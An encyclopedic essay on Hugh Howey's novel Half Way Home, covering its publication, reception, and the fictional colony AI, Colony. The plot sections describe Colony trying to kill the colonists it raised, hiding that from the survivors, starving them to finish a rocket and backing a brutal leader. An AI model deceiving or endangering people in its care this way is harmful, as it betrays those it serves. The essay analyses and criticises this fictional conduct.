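# Hugh Howey's Half Way Home and its colony AI

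## The novel and the mission its AI is given

*Half Way Home* is a short science fiction novel that the American writer Hugh Howey self-published in 2010. On a distant planet, an artificial intelligence called Colony is growing 500 colonists from fertilized eggs in vats, where they learn their trades by simulation. They are meant to wake at thirty as trained adults, but after fifteen years Colony sets fire to the vats. It stops partway, and 59 teenagers get out. Colony then puts them to work on a rocket without telling them why. Porter, one of the 59, narrates the novel.

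Most of the book follows the teenagers as they fall out with one another, but Howey explains the mission early. The reviewer at monochrome.sutic.nu, who bought the novel for that background, found that the first chapter explains how a colony begins, what can go wrong, and what the AI is there to do (*Half Way Home by Hugh Howey*, 2012).

### Writing and publication

Howey drafted the novel during National Novel Writing Month (NaNoWriMo), an event in which participants try to write 50,000 words in November. In a blog post also called *Half Way Home*, he announced that he had reached 25,000 words the day before and expected to reach 50,000 by the end of the second week, if not sooner. That would leave time to edit the manuscript and claim a free printed proof from CreateSpace, a self-publishing service that sponsored the event. He offered to pass the single copy around to anyone who wanted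 a story about fifteen-year-olds fighting on a planet "teetering" between "viability" and "unviability". Colony's two possible verdicts on a planet were therefore part of the story by the middle of the first draft.

The November in question was almost certainly November 2009. Audible lists a 2009 copyright for the audiobook of *Half Way Home*, and the paperback was on Amazon by 3 June 2010, according to Author Wars' publication record.

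Howey was then near the start of his career. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Howey, Hugh* lists four earlier books, all dated 2009, in a young adult space adventure series that opens with *Molly Fyde and the Parsona Rescue*. *Wool*, his story of people living in a deep underground silo, came out in 2011 and made him famous. A reviewer on Hardcover's page for *Half Way Home* (2024) describes the novel as "Howey well before fame".

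The first edition of *Half Way Home*, from Broad Reach Publishing, was a 191-page paperback priced at $11.95. Author Wars also lists a 357-page CreateSpace paperback from 2013 and a 240-page hardcover from 2019, published by John Joseph Adams Books, an imprint of Houghton Mifflin Harcourt. The 2013 edition is probably longer because of its layout, since the 2019 editions are shorter again and one reader complained in 2015 of large print and white space. In *Editorial, January 2016*, Adams (2016) said the imprint would start with new editions of three other Howey novels, which no traditional publisher had issued before. Margins' page for *Chronicle Worlds* describes a 2023 anthology from Samuel Peralta built on the colonization scheme in *Half Way Home*.

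### From launch to landing

The journey to a new colony takes several hundred years, and according to Howey's own summary of *Half Way Home*, sending generations of people is too expensive. The planners instead launch 500 blastocysts, which are human embryos a few days old. Each is a ball of cells that needs no food, air or company on the way. Colony, the AI, travels with them and runs everything.

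Readers give different figures for the size of the program. Cannonball Read's *A sci fi adventure on the evils of imperialism* (2014) describes hundreds of missions. On the Goodreads page for *Half Way Home*, which has the most detailed accounts of the plot, a reviewer called Christopher says there are tens of thousands of ships. The planners expect many missions to fail. Another Goodreads reviewer, oliviasbooks, reports that about half the planets reached so far were unsuitable. With ten thousand ships carrying 500 embryos each, that rate would mean two and a half million destroyed embryos.

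On arrival, Colony surveys the planet. According to the Kirkus review of *Half Way Home*, scientists on Earth presumed only that the world could be habitable, and Colony has to declare it either viable or unviable. oliviasbooks adds that specialized machines carry out a geological analysis, looking for the ingredients of a new civilization.

If the planet is viable, Colony triggers a chemical process that starts the 500 embryos growing. Over the next thirty years, it teaches each colonist in the vats through one-to-one virtual sessions, while its machines outside fell trees, till soil, mine and refine metal, and use the metal to build more machines. When the colonists emerge as adults, the site should be ready for them to farm, mine and govern.

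The published descriptions differ on where the disaster falls in this schedule. The blurb on John Joseph Adams' page for *Half Way Home* puts "an explosion on their vessel" fifteen years in, while the version in BookOwl's listing puts it "fifteen years into their journey", which would leave the teenagers in deep space. The novel's opening lines rule that out, because Porter has existed far longer as a blastocyst than as a person ("Hundreds of years more, in fact").

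Most of the evidence puts the fire fifteen years after landing, though those lines alone would also allow the colonists to grow up during the last stretch of the flight. One Goodreads reviewer remembers it that way, with a crash landing at the end. But according to Kirkus Reviews, the colonists begin growing only after the survey, and Marianne, also on Goodreads, describes a ship that has been on the planet for fifteen years, with mining under way. The blurb of the 2013 edition, reproduced on Bookshare's page for *Half Way Home*, has the narrator waking "fifteen years too early" and mentions no journey, so the mistake seems to come from later marketing copy. The word "explosion" is also misleading, because it hides that Colony lit the fire. The date matters for judging Colony, which by then had fifteen years of observations from the ground and not just a first survey.

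### How the planners design the colonists

Each colonist is assigned a profession before growth begins and, by some accounts, is genetically matched to it. Publishers Weekly writes in its review of *Half Way Home* that Porter "was designed to be the colony psychologist", and a Goodreads reviewer objects to the idea that planners could breed a person to be best at one position.

The colonists' vats are arranged in a circle by order of importance, with psychologists and teachers among those toward the back, so when Colony starts the fire, the flames reach the highest-ranking colonists first. According to oliviasbooks, the survivors include nurses but no doctors, and electricians but no electrical engineers.

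The lessons also follow a fixed order, and some of the book's best detail comes from their interruption. Porter's training in psychology runs chronologically, so at fifteen he knows the theories only up to about the late twentieth century. He is aware of the gap and tries to allow for it. Oliver, a future philosopher, is worse off. His course stopped at an early religious stage, and he sees each new misfortune as the will of God. Some of the farmers know a lot about weather but nothing about raising a crop.

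The colonists' education shows that the planners never considered anyone leaving early. If they had, they would presumably have taught everyone to find food and treat a wound before teaching anyone the history of psychology. Colonists who leave halfway through have learned, between them, the first half of several hundred separate subjects, and much of that is useless without the rest.

The design extends to sex and family. Kirkus Reviews reports that the planners genetically engineered Porter to be gay. The only reviewer to suggest why they did so is the blogger behind Edge Induced Cohesion's *Book Review* (2014), who thinks they wanted Porter, unlike everyone else, to have no children. The blogger does not explain why they would want a childless psychologist. A Goodreads reviewer, E.L. Hine, gives a literary reason instead, that being "the one who is alone" suits Porter's separate role in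 the group. Several critics dislike the device, but within the story it is, like the assigned professions, a part of a colonist's life that someone on Earth decided centuries before that life began.

### The abort, and who profits

If Colony finds a planet unviable, it carries out the abort, which destroys the colonists, the equipment and Colony itself. According to Christopher, Colony burns the site and then sets off a nuclear bomb. Fire would be enough to kill 500 colonists, whether they were embryos or people in vats. The bomb is meant to leave nothing that anyone could copy.

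Two Goodreads reviewers independently attribute the abort to patents. The reviewer oliviasbooks writes that the planners are protecting human technology from "patent piracy", which suggests the ship, the vats and Colony's own machinery. Christopher writes of "patentable information", which could also cover whatever the survey found on the planet. The broader reading fits the business that Andre H. (2019) describes in *Half Way Home*, in which corporations send out the blastocysts to settle new worlds and collect alien DNA, "all for profit". An abandoned ship would benefit any competitor who found it, even a century later, and the abort prevents that.

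When a mission succeeds, the colonists work the planet's mines and send anything valuable back to Earth. Cannonball Read compares the missions to the European voyages of the fifteenth to seventeenth centuries, which brought back gold, spices and slaves for an empire, and considers the parallel hard to miss.

A mining company doesn't need to send people. The reviewer oliviasbooks points out that machines could fly to the planets, dig and return without them, and concludes that mankind sends embryos out of vanity, for the satisfaction of knowing that its offspring will own the future. The mission therefore seems to have two purposes, to make money and to spread the species. A rich and pleasant planet would serve both. But if people could live on a planet that would earn nothing, or less than it put at risk, the two purposes would conflict, and Colony would have to know which came first. The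 form of the abort suggests fairly strongly that money did, since an organization that cared most about its descendants would have little reason to burn them to protect a patent.

### Colony's decision rule

The reviewers' accounts fit together into a rule of roughly this form:

- **Input:** a survey of the planet on arrival, and a continuing assessment of conditions for as long as the colonists are in the vats.
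- **Verdict "viable":** grow the 500, train them for thirty years, prepare the site, and keep assessing.
- **Verdict "unviable":** abort. Burn the site, then destroy what remains with the bomb.
- **Change of verdict:** a viable planet can become unviable at any time, and the action is the same abort.

The last line makes the novel's disaster possible. Marianne says explicitly that Colony keeps judging the planet after its verdict on arrival and may abort at any time. Kirkus Reviews confirms that Colony had already declared Porter's planet viable before it began to burn the vats.

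The colonists' welfare does not appear among the inputs, so it can enter only through the word "viable". If "viable" means that people could live decently on the planet, an abort on arrival can be defended as humane, because Colony destroys embryos that have never felt anything instead of raising 500 people for a life of hunger and an early death. If it means that the planet is worth the investment, the colonists count only as equipment, like the mining machines, and are worth having only on a profitable site. One Goodreads reviewer, Jenna, combines the two meanings, saying that Colony grows the eggs if the planet is viable "and rich with useful resources".

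The humane defence of the abort gets weaker every year. The abort destroys cells if it happens at landing, but fifteen years later it kills teenagers who can think, speak and run from a fire. The rule treats both cases the same way and offers no milder action for the later one. Colony could in principle open the vats, hand over the tools and let the colonists try to survive. They might have managed it on Porter's planet, which Cannonball Read describes as "alien but survivable". The patent motive explains why the planners left that choice out, because living colonists on a written-off planet would still have the ship.

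In *Half Way Home and Abortion*, Howey accepts a reader's description of Colony as the book's villain. He answers "no" to the abort on Porter's planet and leans toward "no" on aborting any colony. By the planners' standards, though, Colony is doing its job when it lights the fire, and it gains nothing, since the bomb would destroy it too.

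## What Colony does after it halts the abort

### The fire and the halt

According to Howey's *A Summary of Half Way Home*, the 59 survivors are the people Colony would have woken last. They survived because the fire stopped before it reached their vats toward the back, not because Colony chose them for anything they could do.

Reviewers differ on how much Colony did to get the teenagers out. Cannonball Read writes that Colony changes its mind and allows them to leave alive. Two Goodreads reviewers describe what sounds more like an escape than a rescue. oliviasbooks writes that Porter wakes in a bursting tube, and Christopher describes naked teenagers running from the burning vats into rain and mud.

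After fifteen years of work by Colony's machines, there are still no crops, clothes or houses, according to Marianne, a Goodreads reviewer. The survivors shelter inside work vehicles and eat fruit that falls from a canopy two thousand feet up, sometimes landing dangerously close to them. Sarah, another Goodreads reviewer, calls it "bomb fruit". There are containers of provisions near a distant mining site, but nobody has yet found a way through the jungle in between.

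### The rocket

Colony responds by ordering the survivors to build a rocket. According to oliviasbooks, it wants them to send crucial information back to Earth within two weeks, and puts this ahead of building shelter, finding the containers or agreeing on any kind of order. It suggests that they use tarpaulin for clothing.

The deadline is hard to explain. A rocket to Earth would presumably need centuries, as the outward journey did, so nobody there would notice a month's delay. The hurry probably comes from something on the planet. Colony may expect the survivors to starve or rebel, or it may only have postponed the abort.

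The survivors build the rocket. Anthony Vicino, a novelist who reviewed the book on Goodreads, finds this absurd because the builders have roughly the education of high school freshmen. Most likely, Colony does the engineering and the teenagers do only the manual work. That would also make them dependent on Colony, because the fire killed the colonists who might have understood the design.

Colony won't say what the rocket is for. It only pushes the survivors ever harder to finish, according to Sarah. Porter has enough training in psychology to doubt that the fire was an accident, and Clare O'Beara, reviewing the novel for Fresh Fiction (2020), says the reader soon suspects that the computer wanted to kill everyone. Colony has an obvious reason to keep quiet, since people who knew it had lit the fire would be unlikely to work for it. It is less clear whether Colony also lies, because oliviasbooks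 calls the fire "supposedly accidental" in a review but doesn't say who told the survivors it was an accident.

### Hickson and the work camp

The survivors' first leader is the highest-ranking boy left alive, who believes the colony can survive. He dies, and Marianne reports that some of the others don't think it was an accident. Hickson, an aggressive security officer, takes his place.

Reviewers disagree about Colony's part in this. Cannonball Read says the AI regains control of the group and imposes the most brutal of them as leader. Publishers Weekly describes a faction that quickly becomes dominant and enforces the AI's timetable, which could mean Hickson seized power and Colony found Hickson useful. No reviewer says Colony had the first leader killed.

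The change of leadership suits Colony, because a leader who expected the colony to last would want to plant crops and send people to look for the containers, which would take workers away from the rocket. The Goodreads reviewer Kaora writes that the settlement becomes more like a work camp under the new leadership. In a review of the French edition, *Une colonie*, blaarrosir writes that the survivors then split into those who do whatever the AI wants and those who question it.

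Colony also has the teenagers make guns out of gold. Sarah objects that gold is too soft and that such a gun would probably explode. Within the story, though, the guns fit Colony's other efforts to keep the work going. Colony can't physically force anyone to go to the building site, so it needs some of the survivors to frighten the others, and oliviasbooks confirms that the dominant groups use deadly weapons to keep people in line. The choice of metal also suggests that gold is plentiful there, since nobody would make guns from it otherwise.

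### The journey to the mining site

With food running short and Colony still refusing to answer questions, Porter leaves with Tarsi, who was training as a teacher, and Kelvin, a farmer. They join a few other deserters heading for the mining site.

Much of the rest of the book follows this journey. The group goes hungry and quarrels over who is in charge. O'Beara mentions tunnels and earthquakes. Huge furry worms live in the forest, and the travellers at first feel some sympathy for them. Porter is upset when one animal is killed, but a reviewer on Hardcover complains that these scruples about the local wildlife later disappear very easily. The Goodreads reviewer Garet Wirth says the characters are riding giant caterpillars towards the end.

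Colony's secrecy works against it. Porter might well have stayed and helped build the rocket if Colony had fed the survivors or given them a believable reason for it. Instead, Colony drives the most suspicious people in the camp towards a place where its machines have been digging for years. Publishers Weekly reports that they discover the planet's secrets there, learn why Colony spared them, and conclude that they have to stop the project "at all costs".

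### What Colony found

Reviewers avoid giving away the twist, so none of them says outright why Colony began the abort, why it stopped, or what the rocket carries. Most of the clues they give point to gold.

The best evidence that something in the novel produces gold is a reader's comment under Howey's post *Hugs and Rainbows for South Carolina*. The reader links to a news story about bacteria that produce pure gold, and jokes that the novel no longer qualifies as speculative fiction because "bugs that poop gold have been found". The joke only works if something in the novel does the same. Separately, Vicino complains that a civilization spread across the galaxy still cares about mining gold "or any other metal". In his post on the book and abortion, Howey lists animal rights and "mineral plunder" among its themes, and a story about animals that produce a precious metal would involve both.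 A reader on Hardcover also noticed a "Dune-esque element". In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, the most valuable substance in the universe comes from the life cycle of giant worms.

Most likely, Colony discovered a creature that makes or concentrates gold, perhaps the worms, and wants to send the secret home. A small cargo of gold would hardly be worth a voyage of several centuries, but the creature's DNA would be, because the sponsors could use it to breed the creature wherever they liked. This fits both the "crucial information" that oliviasbooks mentions and Andre H.'s description of a business built partly on collecting alien DNA.

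The novel doesn't explain why Colony needs a rocket, since a radio signal could carry a genetic sequence to Earth far sooner. The cargo may include a living sample, or Colony may fear that someone else would pick up the signal, since its sponsor would have rivals whether it was a country or a corporation. Boing Boing's *ebook review half way home* (2012) describes a future in which countries compete by colonizing planets, and Howey also writes of a "sponsoring country", although Andre H. says that corporations run the missions.

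The start of the abort is harder to explain than the halt. In Sarah's version, Colony decides at the last minute that something on the planet is worth saving. But Colony had been there for fifteen years, and it would be quite a coincidence if it made the discovery while the vats were burning. One possibility is that Colony already knew about the creature and had undervalued it. Another is that the discovery caused the abort. Colony may have decided that the secret was too valuable to leave with 500 colonists, started the fire, and then realized that it was about to destroy the only copy of the secret.

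Howey's own explanation is more abstract. He compares each mission to a coin flip, and on this planet the coin has landed on its edge, which nobody had planned for. He wrote this summary for a reader who was helping him choose a cover, and he may have left out the gold to avoid spoiling the story.

### The ending

Colony eventually explains itself. Vicino complains that the AI launches into "the quintessential bad-guy monologue" and sounds like a bitter, middle-aged shoe salesman. The reviewer at monochrome.sutic.nu says the ending solves the mystery, but he didn't find the solution believable.

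No reviewer reveals whether the rocket takes off or what becomes of Colony. The survivors seem to fare well. One reviewer says they work their way from "oppressive anarchy" to democratic government, and E.L. Hine writes on Goodreads that Porter becomes their leader in practice. Howey describes the ending as a seeming call for the celebration of life, which suggests that Colony doesn't finish the abort. His summary says the survivors must first convince Colony they have a right to live, but it isn't clear whether they succeed or have to defeat it.

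### Is Colony in conflict with itself?

Most readers will first see a conflict between the mission and the colonists' welfare. Colony puts a rocket ahead of food, offers tarpaulin to people with no clothes, and relies on a violent leader to keep them working. Marianne says the priority "ought to be" food, clothing and shelter, and it's easy to agree with her.

But that is her priority. The conflict is between Colony and the colonists, because Colony would be torn only if it had some directive to look after them for their own sake, and there is little sign of one. It fed and taught them for fifteen years, but a mine needs trained workers, so that doesn't show what it would do once the mine no longer mattered. No reviewer describes Colony hesitating over the survivors' hunger or regretting the deaths of the other 441.

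A better explanation is that two parts of the mission conflict. Colony has to destroy a failed site so that competitors can't take anything from it, and it has to exploit a valuable one. Normally only one of these applies, because a site is either a failure or a success. But according to another review of *Une colonie*, by wildflowerz76, the AI aborts if a planet can't sustain life or can't provide enough resources. A planet could fail one of these tests and do extremely well on the other. If people could barely live on Porter's planet, but one of its animals produced gold, Colony would have good reason both to burn the site and to save it.

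This would explain why Colony stops halfway, and why one Goodreads reviewer, Always Pouting, describes it as going "back and forth" on its decision. It could also explain the deadline, if Colony has only suspended the abort and means to finish it once the rocket has gone. That would satisfy both directives, with the discovery on its way to Earth and nothing left behind for anyone to steal. The survivors would need to live for only about two weeks, so there would be no point in planting crops, and tarpaulin would do for clothes. No reviewer says this is Colony's plan, but it makes sense of more of Colony's behaviour than any other explanation, including its refusal to tell the survivors anything.

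The remaining possibility is that Colony has no inner conflict. On this reading, it keeps assessing the planet, as it was built to do, changes its verdict when new information arrives, and hides its reasons because the sponsors want secrecy. This explanation is simple, and it fits how steadily Colony acts after the fire, since nobody reports it wavering over the rocket.

If Colony had merely returned to its "viable" verdict, it should have resumed building a colony, starting by keeping the remaining colonists alive. Only 59 half-trained people were left, and it needed all of them. Instead, it acts as if the planet were worth robbing but not worth settling, a verdict the planners did not provide for. Boing Boing says that this one AI, out of hundreds, "changes the rules". Edge Induced Cohesion comes closer when it describes a computer "subject to its own crushing limitations". Colony seems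 to be following both of its rules at once, though the planners expected it to need only one in this situation.

New information may still have triggered these events. It would explain when the two directives came into conflict, and that conflict would explain why Colony treats the survivors as it does.

### HAL 9000 and the rules for real AI models

The review by oliviasbooks compares Colony to HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, partly because "Al", her name for Colony, sounds like "HAL". Both computers also keep secrets. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, HAL's makers built it to report information accurately, but officials then ordered it to hide the real purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who were awake, and it can't do both. In the sequel, *2010*, HAL's creator blames the people who told it to lie. HAL kills most of the crew, and with nobody left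 aboard it would have nobody to deceive. Colony doesn't seem to face the same conflict. Nothing in the reviews suggests that it was built to be honest with the colonists, and it needs them alive, at least until the rocket is finished.

None of the reviewers compares Colony with real AI systems, but AI companies now publish rules for models that, like Colony, serve one party on behalf of another. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, lets a business restrict what Claude talks about and keep the business's instructions confidential, but not turn Claude against its users' basic interests. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, and direct them to emergency services when a life is in danger. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise allow a model to keep a developer's instructions private, but by default the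 model shouldn't mislead users, including by leaving out facts that would materially change their understanding. If the planners are the business and the survivors are the users, Colony could refuse to discuss the rocket's design under either set of rules, but it could not let the survivors go hungry to finish the rocket or hide that it had just tried to kill them.

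## How readers, critics and the author judged the book

### Readers who came from *Wool*

*Half Way Home* had a few admirers from the start, including a commenter on Howey's blog who remembers reading it on publication and writing one of its first Amazon reviews. But many who reviewed it over the next few years had read *Wool* first. A reader called Jon recommended *Half Way Home* in the comments under Boing Boing's review of the *Wool* omnibus, saying Howey described it as "Lord of the Flies meets Alien". The site's reviewer read it in a weekend and in March 2012 called it just as engaging as *Wool*.

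The blogger at monochrome.sutic.nu, who was also working through Howey's books, gave this one two out of five in May 2012. He admired the first chapter for its sense of distance. He complained that faster-than-light drives make remote galaxies seem close in most science fiction, whereas Howey's ships take centuries and each step of the expansion lasts many lifetimes. After that chapter, the story reminded him too much of *Lord of the Flies*, William Golding's 1954 novel about schoolboys who turn on one another on an island.

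Cannonball Read's reviewer, who loved *Wool* and its two sequels, was much more positive in September 2014. The reviewer at first took the book for another young adult novel about relationships and authority, but ended up calling it "a powerful essay on the evils of imperialist exploitation" and praised the characters and the pace. This political reading depends mostly on the background that the blogger liked, so the two reviewers disagree more about the teenagers than about the premise.

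On Goodreads, several early readers sided with the blogger. Garet Wirth enjoyed the first twenty pages and thought Howey had made up the rest as he went. The Behrg, a novelist, found the book "undercooked", and a reader called Brian said it deserved more than a month's writing. Both were thinking of NaNoWriMo, but Howey wrote only the draft in that month. Goodreads dates the first edition to 1 May 2010, which left him about five months to revise.

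*Wool* drew readers to *Half Way Home* but also raised their expectations. The reviewer Jenna first read the book a month after finishing the *Wool* trilogy and was disappointed only because it wasn't another *Wool* book. In 2019 Jenna requested an advance copy, thinking it was a new novel, and discovered the mistake too late to cancel. Jenna then reread the book and gave it four stars.

### The 2019 reissue

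The John Joseph Adams edition brought reviews in the trade press, which booksellers and librarians use when deciding what to buy. In June 2019 a Publishers Weekly reviewer called the novel "half-baked". The reviewer liked the setting but thought the characters rarely talk or act like teenagers, Porter's narration is particularly unconvincing, and the tale, like the colony, "feels incomplete".

Kirkus Reviews called *Half Way Home* "fun but deeply flawed", with superficial worldbuilding and a predictable story. The reviewer saw it as a reworking of *Tunnel in the Sky*, Robert Heinlein's 1955 novel about students stranded on an alien planet during a survival test. Kirkus also called the book "the latest from Howey", although it was nine years old, so the reviewer may have held an early self-published novel to the standard of an established bestseller. Clare O'Beara made the same mistake about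 its age in Fresh Fiction the following May, but enjoyed the book, calling it "a breathless read".

The novel's page on John Joseph Adams' website gives a more favorable impression. It quotes part of a review from Booklist, another trade magazine, whose reviewer credits Howey with "no lack of imagination" in devising obstacles for the colonists. It quotes only the sentence about the "atmospheric and alien" setting from Publishers Weekly and omits the next one, which begins with "However". It doesn't quote the Kirkus review.

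The rest of the praise on that page comes from novelists. Neal Stephenson compares the book with Heinlein's young adult novels, and Peter Cawdron praises its "vivid characters" and "realistic science". Cawdron is a friend of Howey's, who mentions losing a board game to him two days earlier in the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Hugh Howey* (2019). Like most publishers' pages, this one is an advertisement, and anyone who read only that page would think the critics had loved the book.

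Andre H., reviewing the book for the website Geeks of Doom in October 2019, found the first part gripping but the ending weak and somewhat predictable. He thought that the novel, at just over 200 pages, was too short to develop its characters or its planet, and that this kept it from joining classics such as *Lord of the Flies* and Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer torments the last five people alive. A reviewer on Hardcover, who gave the book 3.5 stars in 2024, also criticized the ending, calling it "an arbitrary stopping point". The 2012 blogger and the critics who reviewed the 2019 hardcover had much the same complaint, that the premise was better than the story.

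### The ratings

In July 2026, the novel had 15,116 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.71 stars. Rounded down, 22% were five stars, 37% four, 30% three, 7% two and 1% one. On Hardcover, 42 ratings average 3.6.

About three in five of these readers gave the book four stars or more, and fewer than one in ten gave it one or two, so it rarely put them off. Their ratings can't show what a typical reader would think, because readers choose what to read and whether to rate it, and many of these already liked Howey. Christopher, in an enthusiastic Goodreads review dated December 2014, says that nobody on Amazon had rated the book below four stars. Early readers may have liked it more, or there may just have been fewer of them.

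On a Goodreads list of Howey's work, the second and third instalments of *Wool* average 4.15 and 4.33, but later instalments of a series tend to score well because people who disliked the first seldom go on to rate them. *Beacon 23* is a fairer comparison because it isn't part of a longer series, and it averages 3.89. *Half Way Home* is rated a little lower than that, but not low enough to call it a failure.

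In *The Value of Reading*, Howey calls the novel a "fan-favorite" and his sister's favourite, although he was also announcing a discount. When the Science Fiction Book Club asked him in 2019 for his favourites among his own books, he named *I, Zombie*, *Machine Learning* and *Beacon 23*.

### French readers and scholars

Aurélie Tronchet translated the novel into French as *Une colonie*. Audible's page for the French audiobook lists Actes Sud as the translation's copyright holder. LGF published a paperback in April 2024, and its listing quotes two favorable opinions. The magazine *Sciences et Avenir* said Howey had an exceptional talent for creating worlds. A bookseller from Fontenay-sous-Bois called the book a retelling of *Lord of the Flies* and thought it raised questions about identity and our relationship with technology and living things.

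French readers, like English-language ones, were less impressed than the people quoted in the advertising. The French blogger Yuyine wrote in 2022 that the plot was shaky and the dialogue rather hollow, but that some of the thoughts on freedom and living together were sound. Another reader, carly, gave the book two and a half out of five and said it went well until it explained Porter's story. The StoryGraph, a site for logging and reviewing books, also lists English reviews under the French title, including blaarrosir's five-star one, so its page doesn't reliably show what French readers thought.

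No scholarly study of the novel seems to exist. SF Encyclopedia discusses the *Wool* books at some length and gives *I, Zombie* a sentence, but only lists *Half Way Home* among Howey's works. The two most developed arguments about the book took place on blogs and review sites, and Howey took part in both.

### The dispute over Porter

While drafting the novel, Howey joked that its main character "might have sexual identity issues". He later kept this out of the book's description, and some readers took offence when they learned that Porter was gay. In his post *Hugs and Rainbows for South Carolina*, Howey replied that he "might as well warn people that a brunette appears in the story".

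Howey wrote that post after a committee of the South Carolina House voted to cut funding to colleges, including his own College of Charleston, for assigning gay- and lesbian-friendly books to new students. He explains that he wanted a gay protagonist whose story isn't about being gay, because fiction teaches empathy by letting readers see life as another person. He also made the e-book free on NoiseTrade, a site where readers could download books and leave a tip. This cost him money, since *Half Way Home* was one of his best-selling novels and had no sequel for new readers to buy. He hoped the book would make undecided people slightly more accepting, and that a gay character on television or a gay cousin would later make them more so.

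Most of the people who commented on the post already agreed with him. One, who had read the novel in one sitting, said that great science fiction with gay characters was hard to find. A reader who disagreed is a better test of whether the book could change minds. The blogger behind Edge Induced Cohesion borrowed it from a friend in 2014, disapproved of its "sordid and corrupt cultural politics", and finished it without changing his mind.

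In his post, Howey answers readers who object to having a gay protagonist at all, but not those who think he wrote one badly. Cass, a Goodreads reviewer who welcomed the idea, complained in 2012 that Porter sides with the girls, gets overemotional when an animal dies and leaves a more manly boy to break a window. Cass argues that Porter is strong except where Howey thinks being gay would affect him. Kirkus Reviews similarly objected to a hero who is "feminine and weak". The blogger at Edge Induced Cohesion, who unlike Cass didn't welcome a gay protagonist, also calls Porter "a bit of a sissy". E.L. Hine disagrees with them and thinks Howey handled Porter's gradual discovery of his sexuality well.

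The stereotype is the more serious objection, given what Howey wanted the book to do. Reading 200 pages about a timid, tearful gay hero may confirm a prejudiced reader's views.

The other characters drew related complaints. The reviewer on Hardcover was startled that teenagers raised by "carefully programmed machines" immediately adopt traditional gender roles and homophobia, for very thin reasons. suncani, on The StoryGraph, complains that the men explore while the women stay behind and gossip. The colonists have never lived among other people, so they presumably learned their prejudices from Colony's lessons. Howey could have made a good story out of what a machine passes on to the children it teaches, but none of the reviewers thinks he did.

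### The abortion question

The word "abort" also led readers to disagree about whether the book has a message about abortion. On Goodreads, Always Pouting got a "prolife vibe" from the idea that Colony was wrong to destroy cells that could become people. TraceyL also suspected a point about abortion but couldn't work out what it was. E.L. Hine said there was no such message, because programmers use "abort" for ending any program or project.

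In *Half Way Home and Abortion*, Howey replies to a reader who noticed the book's progressive views on the environment and homosexuality, and couldn't see why it made an AI a villain for attempting an abortion. He answers that supporting a freedom doesn't mean approving of everything people do with it. He believes in democracy but dislikes the way many people vote, and in economic freedom but disapproves of people buying houses ten times larger than they need.

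He treats abortion the same way. He is pro-choice, and says he can think of far more cases where abortion is right than wrong, including many where the parents are too poor or unprepared to raise a child. But he thinks some women choose it for bad reasons, such as getting back at a boyfriend after a fight. He considers Colony's decision to abort another bad choice. The post's only commenter replied that abortion is always murder.

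Howey's position is consistent, but the comparison with Colony doesn't quite work. The usual argument for a right to choose is that a woman should decide what happens to her own body, and nobody in *Half Way Home* is pregnant. Colony is a machine that kills teenagers, not embryos, on behalf of an organization centuries away. A reader can condemn that without thinking any particular woman's choice was bad.

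Always Pouting still has a point, since Howey also leans against aborting colonies that are still embryos. He objects to ending lives that have the potential to be "something beautiful", a view close to that of many opponents of abortion. His only explanation for why that potential should count for more on a distant planet than in a pregnancy is that he wouldn't want a child born into circumstances that ruin several lives.

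In *Ask the Author*, Howey says that he starts a story with a message and builds the characters and world around it, and that he doesn't mind if readers miss the message. TraceyL couldn't find the novel's point about abortion, while onemanbookclub complained on The StoryGraph that the book "slowly climbed up onto it's soapbox" and wouldn't recommend it to friends.

### What reviewers thought of Colony

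Reviewers write far more about the teenagers than about Colony, the AI that causes everything that happens to the survivors. Publishers Weekly and Kirkus mention Colony only in their plot summaries. Andre H. lists artificial intelligence among eleven themes but says almost nothing about it. Of 26 reviews on the novel's Goodreads page in July 2026, only two judge how Howey handles the AI.

Anthony Vicino complained about Colony's "bad-guy monologue" and said it sounded like a shoe salesman. A Goodreads reader thought that Porter narrates the book like a machine. Howey might have answered that a machine raised Porter, but that wouldn't explain why Colony itself sounds so human.

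The other is by oliviasbooks, who liked the conflict between trusting the "thing" that raised you and relying on your own judgement. This is probably the most interesting remark any reviewer makes about Colony, because the survivors have to decide whether to believe an AI that taught them almost everything they know, including whatever they would use to judge it.

Edge Induced Cohesion's review describes the computer as "supposedly wise" but far from humane. On The StoryGraph, elysareadsitall says Colony plays only a small part as a character, but finds it creepy as the representative of the greedy governments that sent the colonists out. The reviewer suncani sees "literally no nuance here", because the corporations and their AI are simply bad and the people left at the end are good.

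That is a fair criticism of how Howey presents Colony, but a less fair one of the situation he puts it in, where two parts of its mission seem to conflict. If Colony's big speech is as crude as Vicino says, many readers would remember Colony only as a villain.
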